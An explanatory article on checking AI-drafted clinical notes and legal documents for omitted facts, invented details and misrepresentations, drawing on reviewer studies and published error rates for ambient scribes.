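# Checking AI drafts for missing facts and invented details in medicine and law

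## What is being checked: drafts, sources and two kinds of error

In AI drafting, a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict which words come next, writes the first version of a document, which a person then reads, edits and signs. Doctors use it for clinical notes and summaries of patients' records, and lawyers use it for case summaries, contract analyses and briefs. The American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026) reports that 30% of surveyed physicians use AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 47% of law-firm attorneys use AI at least three times a week, with document creation and summary among the main uses.

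In medicine the drafting tool is often an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how a microphone picks up the conversation, speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft, sometimes also using the patient's existing record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft before it enters the record. Legal drafting has no fixed sequence. A lawyer may upload a file and ask for a summary, or describe an argument and ask for a brief. Either way, the person who signs is responsible for the result. The D.C. Bar, the professional body for lawyers in Washington, says that the lawyer remains responsible for reviewing and verifying the final output, however the work gets done.

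Verifying a draft means comparing it with its source, the material it should reflect. For a clinical note, the source is the recording or transcript of the consultation and the patient's record. For a case summary, it is the case file, which may be the pleadings, statements and exhibits of a lawsuit or the notes from a hospital stay. For a contract analysis, it is the contract, including its schedules and amendments. For a brief, it is the evidence in the case and the court decisions and statutes the brief cites. A checker can read an entire file or contract but not all the law a brief might have cited, so a missing authority is harder to find than a missing clause.

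### Omission, fabrication and misrepresentation

An omission is a fact in the source that matters for the document's purpose but is missing from the draft. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and catalogued the errors. In one consultation, the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. A legal equivalent would be a supply contract analysis that gives the price, term and renewal date but leaves out a clause allowing the supplier to end the contract on thirty days' notice.

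A fabrication is a statement, citation or quotation with no basis in any source. One scribe's note included a claim that the patient's symptoms affected their sleep, though nobody had mentioned sleep during the consultation. In law, the best-known fabrication is a citation to a case that does not exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for software that verifies legal citations, lists this first among citation errors.

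Misrepresentation is a false account of something real. Fox and colleagues found a note that attributed a cancer to the patient's mother when, according to the transcript, the maternal grandmother had it. In a legal draft, the equivalent error is citing a real decision for a proposition it does not support. *Who Checks the Citations?* gives the example of a court's statement that certain rules "cannot support a claim". If the draft drops the word "cannot", the case is cited for the opposite of what the court said, even though its name, date and page number are still correct.

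These errors are sometimes hard to tell apart. In another of the consultations, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied. Because the clinician did mention the splint, the error is better described as a misrepresentation than a fabrication. Elsewhere, a clinician specified up to two 500mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note listed "500mg up to four times daily". Omitting the number of tablets halved the maximum dose. A checker can catch this false statement by comparing it with the transcript, so it too counts as a misrepresentation.

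Many writers call several of these errors hallucinations, but they disagree about which ones. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, apply the term to any sentence in a note that the transcript does not support, whether the sentence is made up, reverses a negative or asserts a cause that nobody stated. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, presents a taxonomy that also counts consequential omissions as hallucinations. The legal publisher LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", but Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, objected that this is true only in the narrowest sense, that the links lead to real documents. A tool that linked only to *Brown v. Board of Education*, whatever the question, would meet that standard. Magesh and colleagues count an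 answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or if it is "misgrounded", meaning that the cited source does not support the claim.

Fabrication and misrepresentation need separate names because they require different checks. Looking up a citation exposes an invented case, but it doesn't expose a false holding attributed to a real case, because the real case is in the database. To catch that error, someone has to read the decision and compare it with the sentence in the brief. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) also argues that a dissent, a district court decision, an agency's FAQ page and a controlling statute do not support the same kind of claim. Even an accurate quotation from a dissenting judge is a misrepresentation if it is presented as what the court decided.

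### Why language models invent and leave out

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace invented details to how developers train and test models. In the initial training, a model learns the statistical regularities of text. Spelling is regular, so models rarely get it wrong, but birthdays follow no pattern. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones that look just as plausible. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to error-free text will still produce such errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

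Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use to measure progress give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Training towards such tests favours guessing, because even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average. The guesses also tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". Case names, page references and drug doses are arbitrary in much the same way as birthdays, and many of them are rare. *PhantomBench* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to make something up about it. This is a particular worry in healthcare and law because of their specialised vocabularies.

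That account fits best when a model answers from memory. A drafting tool has a source to work from, which helps, but the same habit appears where the source has gaps. The scribes that Fox and colleagues examined sometimes supplied a name when the patient's was inaudible on the recording, in one case using the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. When a patient said that the pain "started yesterday", a note gave a calendar date. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products flagged a gap instead, so these examples do not show how often scribes invent details. Errors can also occur when the source is complete. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes legal models that distort or overgeneralise the authoritative documents in their input, for instance by misstating what a case held.

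Omission has more ordinary causes, mainly that a draft is shorter than its source. In the collections on which Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested their error-flagging software, the notes behind a discharge summary averaged 358 sentences and the AI summary about a tenth of that, so nine in ten sentences have to be cut or merged with others. O'Kane and colleagues contrast transcription, which only has to be faithful to what people said, with writing a note, which takes judgement about what can safely be left out. A note's format can also exclude important information in advance. One of the three scribes repeatedly left out the working diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient, but kept the advice that followed from it. Because this happened under both of that product's templates, Fox and colleagues attributed it to the product's note format.

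Some facts go missing before the model starts to write. Speech recognition often drops or mistranscribes a murmured "mm-hm" or "uh-uh", which may have been the patient's answer to a question. It also garbles words. O'Kane and colleagues cite a test in which an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day was transcribed as at least ten minutes. A draft that repeated the ten minutes would match the transcript but be wrong about the consultation. When the recording and transcript disagree, the recording is the source.

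Other facts are not in the notes yet. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split the physicians' own discharge summaries for 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 separate facts and had a language model look for each one in the notes written earlier in the stay. It found support for 18.8% of them. The rest may be decisions the doctor made at discharge, things learned from talking to the patient, or conclusions drawn from the whole stay, and the method cannot tell these apart. A model that has only the earlier notes cannot be expected to supply a follow-up plan the doctor has yet to write down, so a better summariser would not have prevented the omission. The signer still has to add the missing plan to the document.

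### Two checks that run in opposite directions

Finding these errors takes two different checks. A support check tests whether the source backs each statement in the draft, which finds fabrications and misrepresentations. Omissions are found with a completeness check, which tests whether each important fact in the source appears in the draft.

Asgari and colleagues, several of whom work at a company that makes an AI scribe, had doctors check for both kinds of error by hand. Two clinicians checked whether the transcript gave evidence for each sentence in the AI-written note, and whether the note covered each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Bedi and colleagues built software that puts red flags on sentences in the summary that the source may not support, and blue flags on sentences in the source that look important and seem to be missing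 from the summary. The blue flags are on the source because an omission leaves no text in the summary to mark.

Neither check can replace the other. If a patient reports chest pain and an aspirin allergy, a note that says only "Patient attended with chest pain" passes a support check because everything in it is true, but leaving out the allergy makes it dangerous. A brief has the same problem if every citation is real and every quotation exact but it never mentions the controlling decision that goes the other way. A note that reproduces the whole consultation but adds a penicillin allergy nobody mentioned is also dangerous, yet it passes a completeness check. Bedi and colleagues therefore set separate thresholds for the two kinds of flag and offer a separate statistical guarantee for each, with no joint one. Some errors fail both checks. When a note attributes the grandmother's cancer to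 the mother, a support check flags the mother's cancer as unsupported and a completeness check flags the grandmother's as missing.

The two checks also involve different amounts of work. A support check covers only the statements in the draft, which is about 36 sentences for a discharge summary like those above. A completeness check starts from the 358 sentences in the source, most of which do not belong in the summary. According to *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), omissions are harder to detect because there is no fixed set of claims to verify. Someone must first read the source and decide which facts the draft should have contained.

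### When leaving something out is an error

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper on automated checking, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) concede that a concise note can legitimately leave out facts from the transcript. This affects which omissions count as errors in their audit of the three scribes. The audit began with a deliberately wide search for possible errors, then told two AI reviewers to reject whatever they defensibly could. In another pass, one of those models re-read 40 of the rejected omissions. It classed 17 as immaterial and 9 as things that a note of that kind does not need. In 10 more, the fact was in the note under a different heading.

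A fact counts as omitted if it is important and the draft does not cover it. Bedi and colleagues use this definition and score its two parts separately. As those 10 cases show, checkers need to agree in advance on what "cover" means. An allergy mentioned halfway through the history but not under "Allergies" is present for someone who reads the whole note but absent for someone who checks only that section.

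"Important" is harder to define, and people who have not agreed on a definition will disagree about individual facts. Lin and colleagues gave two board-certified clinicians 250 sentences that their software had flagged as possible omissions from hospital summaries. At least one clinician judged 141 of them to be meaningful omissions, but both did so for only 71, about half of those. Neither had treated the patients, which may have made it harder to tell what mattered.

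Written criteria seem to help graders agree on which facts matter. Fox and colleagues had language models grade facts by importance and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two graders agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Two models reached 0.177 without written criteria, and two others reached 0.662 with a written rubric. Because the second run used different graders and some different facts, we can't credit the whole gain to the rubric. The graders were also models, not doctors. Still, the rubric's main question is easy to reuse. It is whether losing the fact would plausibly change what a clinician does or the patient's safety.

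Asgari and colleagues use nearly the same test, calling an omission major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions, the test is whether the information was necessary for safe and effective care. Lin and colleagues instead define a fact's importance as the probability that a clinician would have included it, which their software learns from thousands of summaries written by doctors. This is practical for software, but a fact that those doctors routinely left out will score as unimportant however much harm its absence does, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. It is therefore safer for a person about to sign a draft to judge an omission by its consequences.

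How serious an omission is depends on who will use the document and for what. Suppose a contract lets a customer cancel if the supplier is sold. A manager who only wants to know when the next payment is due doesn't need to hear about that clause, but for a company about to buy the supplier, it may be the most important sentence in the contract. A checker can't tell whether an analysis that leaves the clause out is a fair summary without knowing what question the analysis was meant to answer.

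## Why reading the draft alone misses these errors

Suppose the lawyer for the company buying that supplier reads the AI's analysis carefully but never opens the contract. She will catch some mistakes, such as two dates that contradict each other or a price in the wrong currency. She is much less likely to catch a missing or invented clause. Reading more closely would not help much, because the information she needs is only in the contract.

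### What a reader can question

People usually check a document by reacting to what it says. A doctor who reads that a patient takes 5mg of ramipril a day can ask whether that is the right drug and dose, but is not prompted to ask about a fact the draft leaves out. For example, the earlier chest-pain note left out the aspirin allergy, so a reader would have no reason to think about allergies.

To notice that a draft leaves something out, a reader has to know what it should contain. Without the source, the reader must rely on general knowledge of such documents or memory of the particular case. General knowledge is better for finding missing topics than missing facts. A lawyer who knows that supply contracts deal with termination will notice if an analysis never mentions it. But if the analysis says that the supplier can terminate for non-payment and omits its right to terminate on thirty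 days' notice, the topic looks covered. Memory of the case is more specific, but it fades, and only people who were involved have it. A doctor who signs a note straight after the consultation may remember an allergy that the note omits, but a supervisor who was not in the room cannot.

Fox and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why AI reviewers do badly on omissions, which leave no text to point at. They also cite Chen and colleagues, who argue that a reviewer can check only for items it can name, so it must list what should be there before it can confirm that nothing is missing. This reasoning also applies to human reviewers, but only experiments on people can show whether they fail as badly as machines do.

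Some omissions do leave traces. Fox and colleagues tried to make test notes by deleting one fact from each. A panel of AI models rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. In one note they kept, the clinician's impression relies on an examination finding that the examination section no longer records. An attentive reader could spot that mismatch without a transcript. But about two-thirds of the facts in their complete notes appeared in only one place, and omitting such a fact may leave no mismatch to spot.

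Unlike a missing fact, an invented detail is on the page for the reader to question, but it usually seems plausible because language models invent the kind of thing that belongs in the document. The scribe's invented remark about sleep, for example, would be true of many patients, so a reader who asks whether it could be right will conclude that it could. The reader needs to know whether anyone actually said it, and can't find that out from the note alone.

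In a more serious example, Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes they audited recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations, presenting things the patient said as the doctor's findings. The doctor who made the call could catch this immediately, since nobody can examine a patient by telephone. A colleague who read the note a month later, without knowing the consultation was by phone, would see only a normal-looking examination.

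Misrepresentations can go unnoticed in the same way. A family history that says the mother had cancer, when it was actually the grandmother, is just as believable as the correct one. A reviewer who reads only for plausibility therefore catches the wilder errors but misses the ones that later readers are most likely to believe.

### Missing features and easy reading

Animals and people learn more easily from something that is present than from something that is absent, which is called the feature-positive effect. In *Discrimination Learning with the Distinctive Feature on Positive or Negative Trials*, Jenkins and Sainsbury (1970) trained pigeons to tell apart two displays that differed only in one small feature. When the feature was on the display that brought food, the pigeons learned to peck at that one. When it was on the other display, so that its absence signaled food, they mostly kept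 pecking at both. Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) reported the same effect in people in *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects*. Their participants had to work out what made some patterns "good", and found it much harder when the answer was a missing symbol.

Reviewing a document is more like the task in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) than like learning a rule over many trials. The researchers showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, divided into branches such as the battery and the fuel system, with a final branch for all other problems. People estimated how often each branch would be to blame. Those whose diagrams lacked several major branches should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems", but they counted only a small part of them there. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing,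 which suggests that expertise protects only partially. Consumer psychologists, including Frank Kardes and David Sanbonmatsu, later called this insensitivity omission neglect. But people in such experiments usually have no reason to suspect a gap, whereas someone signing an AI draft can know that gaps are common.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) found that people were somewhat more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the colour of the print made them easy to read against the background. AI drafts are usually easy to read whether or not they are accurate, so the same bias may lead readers to accept invented or altered details. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment varied the colour of the print and not the quality of the prose, and most participants did not know whether the statements were true.

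Readers can also miss an error when they know the correct answer. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. The mistake is easy to miss because Moses and Noah have much in common. A note that says "mother" where the patient said "grandmother" contains the same kind of substitution, and even the doctor who heard the patient may not notice it.

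### Reviewers who read without the source

These experiments make the argument plausible, but they did not involve professionals checking drafts in their own field. The most direct test with doctors is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, described in PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians from a hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 online patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them before the replies were "sent".

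On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the four flawed drafts. For each draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a draft is sound.

Fox and colleagues, who describe this as a review without the source document, report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors (statements that were wrong). Because the study counted edits, a physician who noticed a missing fact but thought it too minor to add would count as having missed it. The study was also a simulation with only four flawed drafts, so one unusually easy or difficult error could have shifted the results considerably.

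Doctors do better when an error conflicts with medical knowledge. MEDEC is a collection of clinical texts for testing error detection. Each text is either correct or contains one error, in which wrong content has replaced the right content, and there is no source to compare it with. According to Fox and colleagues, two physicians judging whether each text contained an error were right 81% and 69% of the time on one part of the collection, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. These figures include correct texts recognised as correct, so they are not detection rates, and they come from only two people.

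MEDEC shows that doctors can catch some errors without seeing the patient's record, such as a treatment that doesn't suit the diagnosis. But it doesn't measure how often they notice an invented detail that makes medical sense, such as a penicillin allergy the patient doesn't have, and none of the errors it includes are omissions.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested radiologists on both kinds of error in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. They planted 64 errors in a set of 100 Chinese emergency reports and had 12 radiologists look for them. Twelve of the errors were omissions, and individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of those. Across all 12 radiologists, the total was 89 of a possible 144, or 62%. The radiologists caught almost the same share of insertions, which were wrong words or phrases the researchers had added (60 of a possible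 96, or 63%).

That is about twice the rate in the patient-message study, probably because many of the omissions were easier to find. A radiology report has a findings section, which describes what the images show, and an impression, which gives the conclusion. In one example of an omission from Shen and colleagues, the findings describe thickened sinus linings with fluid, but the impression is "Normal study". The missing fact is a few lines above the impression, so a radiologist who compares the two sections is checking the impression against its source.

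The four senior radiologists caught 75% of the omissions and 88% of the insertions, while the four residents caught 44% and 41%. Experience seems to have made the senior radiologists better proofreaders in general. If it had only given them a fuller mental list of what a report should contain, it should have helped mainly with omissions. These comparisons are rough because there were only 12 omissions and 8 insertions per reader. The test was also artificial, since the radiologists were reading to find errors and half of the reports contained at least one. When Shen and colleagues ran their AI checker on 800 real reports, it found 117 true errors, about one for every seven reports.

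### Reviewers who already knew the case

In two other studies, doctors edited AI drafts after they had studied the patient's case. In one, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand, took an hour's break, then edited AI drafts for the same cases. An audit of the 50 drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

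Five out of six is a much better result than in the patient-message study, but these physicians had written their own note on that patient earlier in the session, so they knew roughly what had been done and could check the draft against it. A doctor who uses an AI tool to avoid writing the note has no such note to compare. The result also covers only one invented detail, so it is weak evidence of how often doctors would remove others.

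The same audit found six omissions in the drafts. Song and colleagues checked the physicians' handwritten notes for the missing items and found that 21 of 36 had left out the same thing. They took this as a sign that the items were not very important. That may be right, but it also means that the physicians' own notes would often not have helped to find the gap. Song and colleagues did not report how many physicians restored the missing items when editing the drafts, so the audit can't show whether omissions were harder to correct than the invented splint.

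The edited notes do show that a draft strongly shapes the final document. For five of the six physicians, the edited note was closer in wording to the AI draft than to the note the same physician had written by hand. Three other doctors, who did not know which notes were which, rated the edited notes as more concise than the raw drafts but slightly less complete (4.23 versus 4.34 out of 5). The physicians evidently trimmed more than they added. The drop in completeness was small, and it was not statistically significant when Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case.

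The second study gave doctors less time. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. They took 100 admissions to a New York hospital system, each with one hospital course written by the patient's doctors and another generated by AI. Ten residents, who did not know which was which, had ten minutes to read a patient's record and then three minutes to edit each text. Senior doctors, who did not know either, then compared the edited versions in pairs.

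In 52 of 200 comparisons, the senior doctors judged that the edited physician version had less invented or erroneous content than the edited AI version. They favored the AI version in 19 and saw no difference in 129. Most differences were slight, and the senior doctors attributed many of the AI errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues still call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried doctors to make more documentation errors than they do now.

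The study does not give a detection rate, because the senior doctors saw only the edited texts. The AI drafts may have started with more errors, or the residents may have been less likely to correct them, or both. The software was an early design that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues say newer models no longer need this workaround.

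The senior doctors did, however, rate the edited AI versions as clearly more complete, because they more consistently covered how patients arrived, what treatment they had and their condition at discharge. An AI draft can therefore leave out less than a busy doctor would. That does not make its remaining omissions easier to see, and readers may have less reason to look for them when a text covers all the expected topics.

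### Whether people find omissions harder than inventions

Omissions are the harder errors for AI reviewers to find, but the evidence doesn't show the same for people. In the patient-message study, physicians missed both kinds of error at about the same rate, and the radiologists' results for omissions and insertions were almost identical. Fox and colleagues, who had no human reviewers in their own study, cautiously conclude that people miss omissions "but not selectively".

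This weakens only the strongest form of the argument from absence. Readers still can't find a missing fact unless something else prompts them to think of it. But the studies cast doubt on the assumption that wrong statements are easy to find compared with omissions. Many are not, because a plausible false statement gives the reader no more reason for suspicion than a gap does. To catch either one, the reader needs to know what happened or what the contract says. The detection rates for omissions and false statements in any one experiment therefore depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted. If they had planted absurd drug doses and trivial omissions, the omissions would have looked much harder to find. Glaring omissions and subtle false statements could have reversed the result.

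The psychology experiments tested what people do with the information they are given, but people also bring their own habits to what they read. A doctor reading a note, for example, has habits such as always looking for allergies, and these prompt the doctor to ask about some of what is missing. That may be one reason the physicians in the patient-message study found any omissions at all. Such habits work best for facts that every note should contain and worst for facts specific to one patient.

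Even with the source beside them, clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues found only about half of the omissions. A check against a transcript also depends on how complete the transcript is. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) compared AI transcripts of 12 practice consultations with a physician's handmade transcripts. The AI dropped an average of 51 words per consultation and added only 9. It lost 5.5% of the words spoken by the actors playing patients, but only 1.2% of those spoken by the medical students playing doctors. The study used one scenario and one transcription tool, so other systems may do better or worse. But if a transcript omits a patient's mention of an allergy, only the recording or the clinician's memory can reveal the gap.

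All of these studies are small, and most are artificial. One had 20 physicians as reviewers, another had 12 radiologists, the two editing studies had six and ten doctors, and MEDEC had two physicians. No study had the same people check the same drafts first without the source and then with it, which would be the most direct way to measure what reading alone misses. None tested lawyers. The percentages therefore can't be applied to legal work, but the reasoning can, because a missing clause in a contract analysis leaves a lawyer with as little to question as a missing fact in a clinical note leaves a doctor.

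## How many errors to expect in an AI clinical note

A doctor signing notes from an ambient scribe can expect about one note in three to contain an error that clearly needs correcting. Perhaps one in twenty contains an error that could seriously harm the patient, and nearly every note leaves out or alters something small. These are rough figures for scribes tested between 2024 and 2026. Published error rates range from under 2% to over 90%, depending on what researchers counted and how strictly.

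### About one note in three

The one-in-three figure rests on two studies with very different methods. In the first, Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes, producing most of the notes in August 2026. Of the 142 consultations, 57 were recordings of UK primary care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote. One product wrote each note in two formats, which brought the total to 565 notes.

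The audit's wide search checked every note twelve times and found 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to send to the two sceptical AI reviewers. A third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). A doctor among the authors checked 21 of the 618 without knowing which possible errors had passed this review, and judged 20 to be real. An independent clinician checked another 12 and judged them all to be real.

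None of the scribes had access to a patient record, so they could not look up the patient's name or sex when a recording did not include it. A scribe linked to the record would often have these details, and would also have the date of the visit. If invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues caution that this is not an estimate for linked products either, since a record might prevent only some of those errors, or cause new ones when it conflicts with the conversation.

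The largest group of errors, 111 of the 618 findings, concerned allergies and medicines. One note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. Another changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to the antihistamine cetirizine. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. These errors appeared in 33 of the 142 consultations, so they were not confined to a few difficult recordings.

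Across ten telephone consultations, two of the scribes recorded physical examinations. In one, the clinician says they can't examine the patient as they normally would at this point, yet the note has a physical examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues did not know how many of their other consultations took place by telephone, so they give no rate for this error. Another 46 findings were plans or options that the notes recorded as done, such as an ECG still to be booked or a choice between two antibiotics that was recorded as two prescriptions.

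The average combines very different error rates. Errors appeared in 43.4% of notes from the recorded UK consultations but in under 20% of notes from the scenarios the researchers wrote. Across the three products, the share of notes with an error ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%. This is not a fair ranking, because the product with the lowest rate received written transcripts while the other two received audio.

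Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI notes need checking. They did not use the company's products in the measurements, and they published their instructions to the models and the transcript evidence for every finding. They did not name the scribes or release the notes, so nobody else can confirm the figures for each scribe.

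The second study, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026), used real patients. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of their own draft notes. They found at least one problem in 114 notes (32%). Omissions were the most common problem, in 18% of notes. The physicians found invented information in 11.5%, and in 9.3% they found that the scribe got something from the conversation wrong or attributed it to the wrong person.

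The physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. In 19 notes (5.3%), they gave an error one of the top two ratings, for serious or imminent risk. One such note wrongly said that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

The two studies' figures are almost the same partly by luck. The physicians at Davis had no transcript to check the notes against and typically rated them about four hours after the visit, so they probably forgot some of what the scribe had left out. They were also volunteers, and most rated fewer notes than the hospital had asked for. Fox and colleagues had the transcripts but told their AI reviewers to reject anything arguable. Both methods tend to miss errors, so one in three is better treated as a minimum than a midpoint for these products.

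### From errors per sentence to errors per note

Asgari and colleagues, who include employees of a scribe company, checked notes sentence by sentence and reported percentages that look far more reassuring. Across 450 AI-written notes, their 50 doctors found that 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) had no support in the transcript, and that the notes left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

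But doctors sign whole notes, and these averaged 29 sentences. Suppose that each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing an invention, and that an invention in one sentence makes an invention in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a 30-sentence note has at least one is then

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one invention is about 14% for a 10-sentence note and 59% for a 60-sentence note. The doctors classed 44% of the inventions as major, so a 30-sentence note has about an 18% chance of containing at least one major invention.

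The assumption of independence is doubtful. Asgari and colleagues tested 18 set-ups of the software on 25 consultations each, and one set-up produced 54 of the 191 inventions. In that set-up, the model first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them. If its notes were of average length, leaving it out lowers the rate to about 1.1% per sentence and the chance of at least one invention in a 30-sentence note to about 29%. A hospital that uses one fixed set-up could therefore see a rate well above or below the published average.

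Errors can also bunch together within a note. If the software mistranscribes a drug name, the wrong drug may appear in the history, the medication list and the plan. Fox and colleagues counted an average of 1.09 findings per note, but most notes had none and one had 18. Their twelve searches could report the same error more than once, which explains part of this bunching. By their lowest estimate, the 618 findings represent about 265 separate errors. If those errors were scattered at random over the 565 notes, about 37% of the notes would have at least one, but only 31% did. This suggests some bunching, so a reviewer who finds one error in a note has a reason to look harder for others.

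On average, the doctors found 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.4 invented ones per note, or nine omissions for every invention. The percentages show a smaller gap, with omissions a little more than twice as common, because the 3.45% omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, while the invention rate is a share of the sentences in the notes. The transcripts had almost four times as many sentences. Most of the omissions were minor, but even among major errors, omissions outnumbered inventions by 286 to 84. A reviewer who only checks whether each statement in the note is true would miss the omissions.

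These rates depend heavily on the developer's instructions to the model. Between two of the set-ups, Asgari and colleagues rewrote the instructions to ask for, among other things, all important negative findings and a statement on drug allergies in every note. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across 25 notes.

### Rates that measure something else

Some of the most alarming figures come from a procurement test and do not describe a typical scribe note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose AI scribes for its doctors. The province's procurement agency had sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had assessed the resulting notes. Of the 20 vendors the agency approved, 9 had submitted notes with invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had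 mentioned. Twelve had submitted notes that named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 had missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

These are percentages of vendors, so they don't show what share of notes contains an error. A vendor with one bad note out of two counts the same as a vendor with two bad notes. Because all the vendors worked from the same recordings, one hard-to-hear drug name might explain many of the 12 wrong drugs. The vendors also produced their notes offline. The Auditor General warned that they could have run the recordings several times or altered the results, although they had signed a statement that the notes were unedited.

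Second-hand accounts can leave out such distinctions. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, reports that 30% of vendors had incomplete notes. That matches the six vendors whose notes had gaps about mental health in both tests, but 85% of vendors had such gaps in at least one test. Participants in the institute's discussion noted that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025.

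The Ontario audit does show that official approval is weak evidence of accuracy. Note accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score and had no minimum mark, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still win approval.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) also found a high error rate in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They asked GPT-4 to summarise doctors' written notes on 100 emergency visits, and emergency medicine residents compared the summaries with the notes. Only 33% of the summaries had no errors. The residents found invented details in 42%, omissions in 47% and inaccurate information in 10%.

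The model was a version from 2023, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. Unlike a scribe, it had to cut notes of about 800 words to about 235, which forced it to leave a lot out. And 15 of the 48 inventions filled gaps where the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes. One of these was the most dangerous error, a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine. Doctors' notes don't normally have such blanks, but an inaudible stretch of a recording leaves a similar gap, and the scribes in the newer study filled those with invented names.

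### How the reviewer's standard changes the count

Even when two studies count the same thing, they may disagree about what counts as an error. To measure how much this matters, Fox and colleagues had one AI model judge 1,295 possible errors from 115 of their notes under two sets of instructions, with the same transcripts and settings. The model confirmed 9.3% of the errors when told to reject any that it could defensibly reject. It confirmed 79.0% when told to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

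The reviewer found at least one error in 27.8% of the 115 notes under the stricter instruction and in 96.5% under the more lenient one. A model from another developer, given the same strict instruction, found errors in 54.8% of the notes, so the headline figure of 31.3% would probably have been higher if the study had relied on that model alone.

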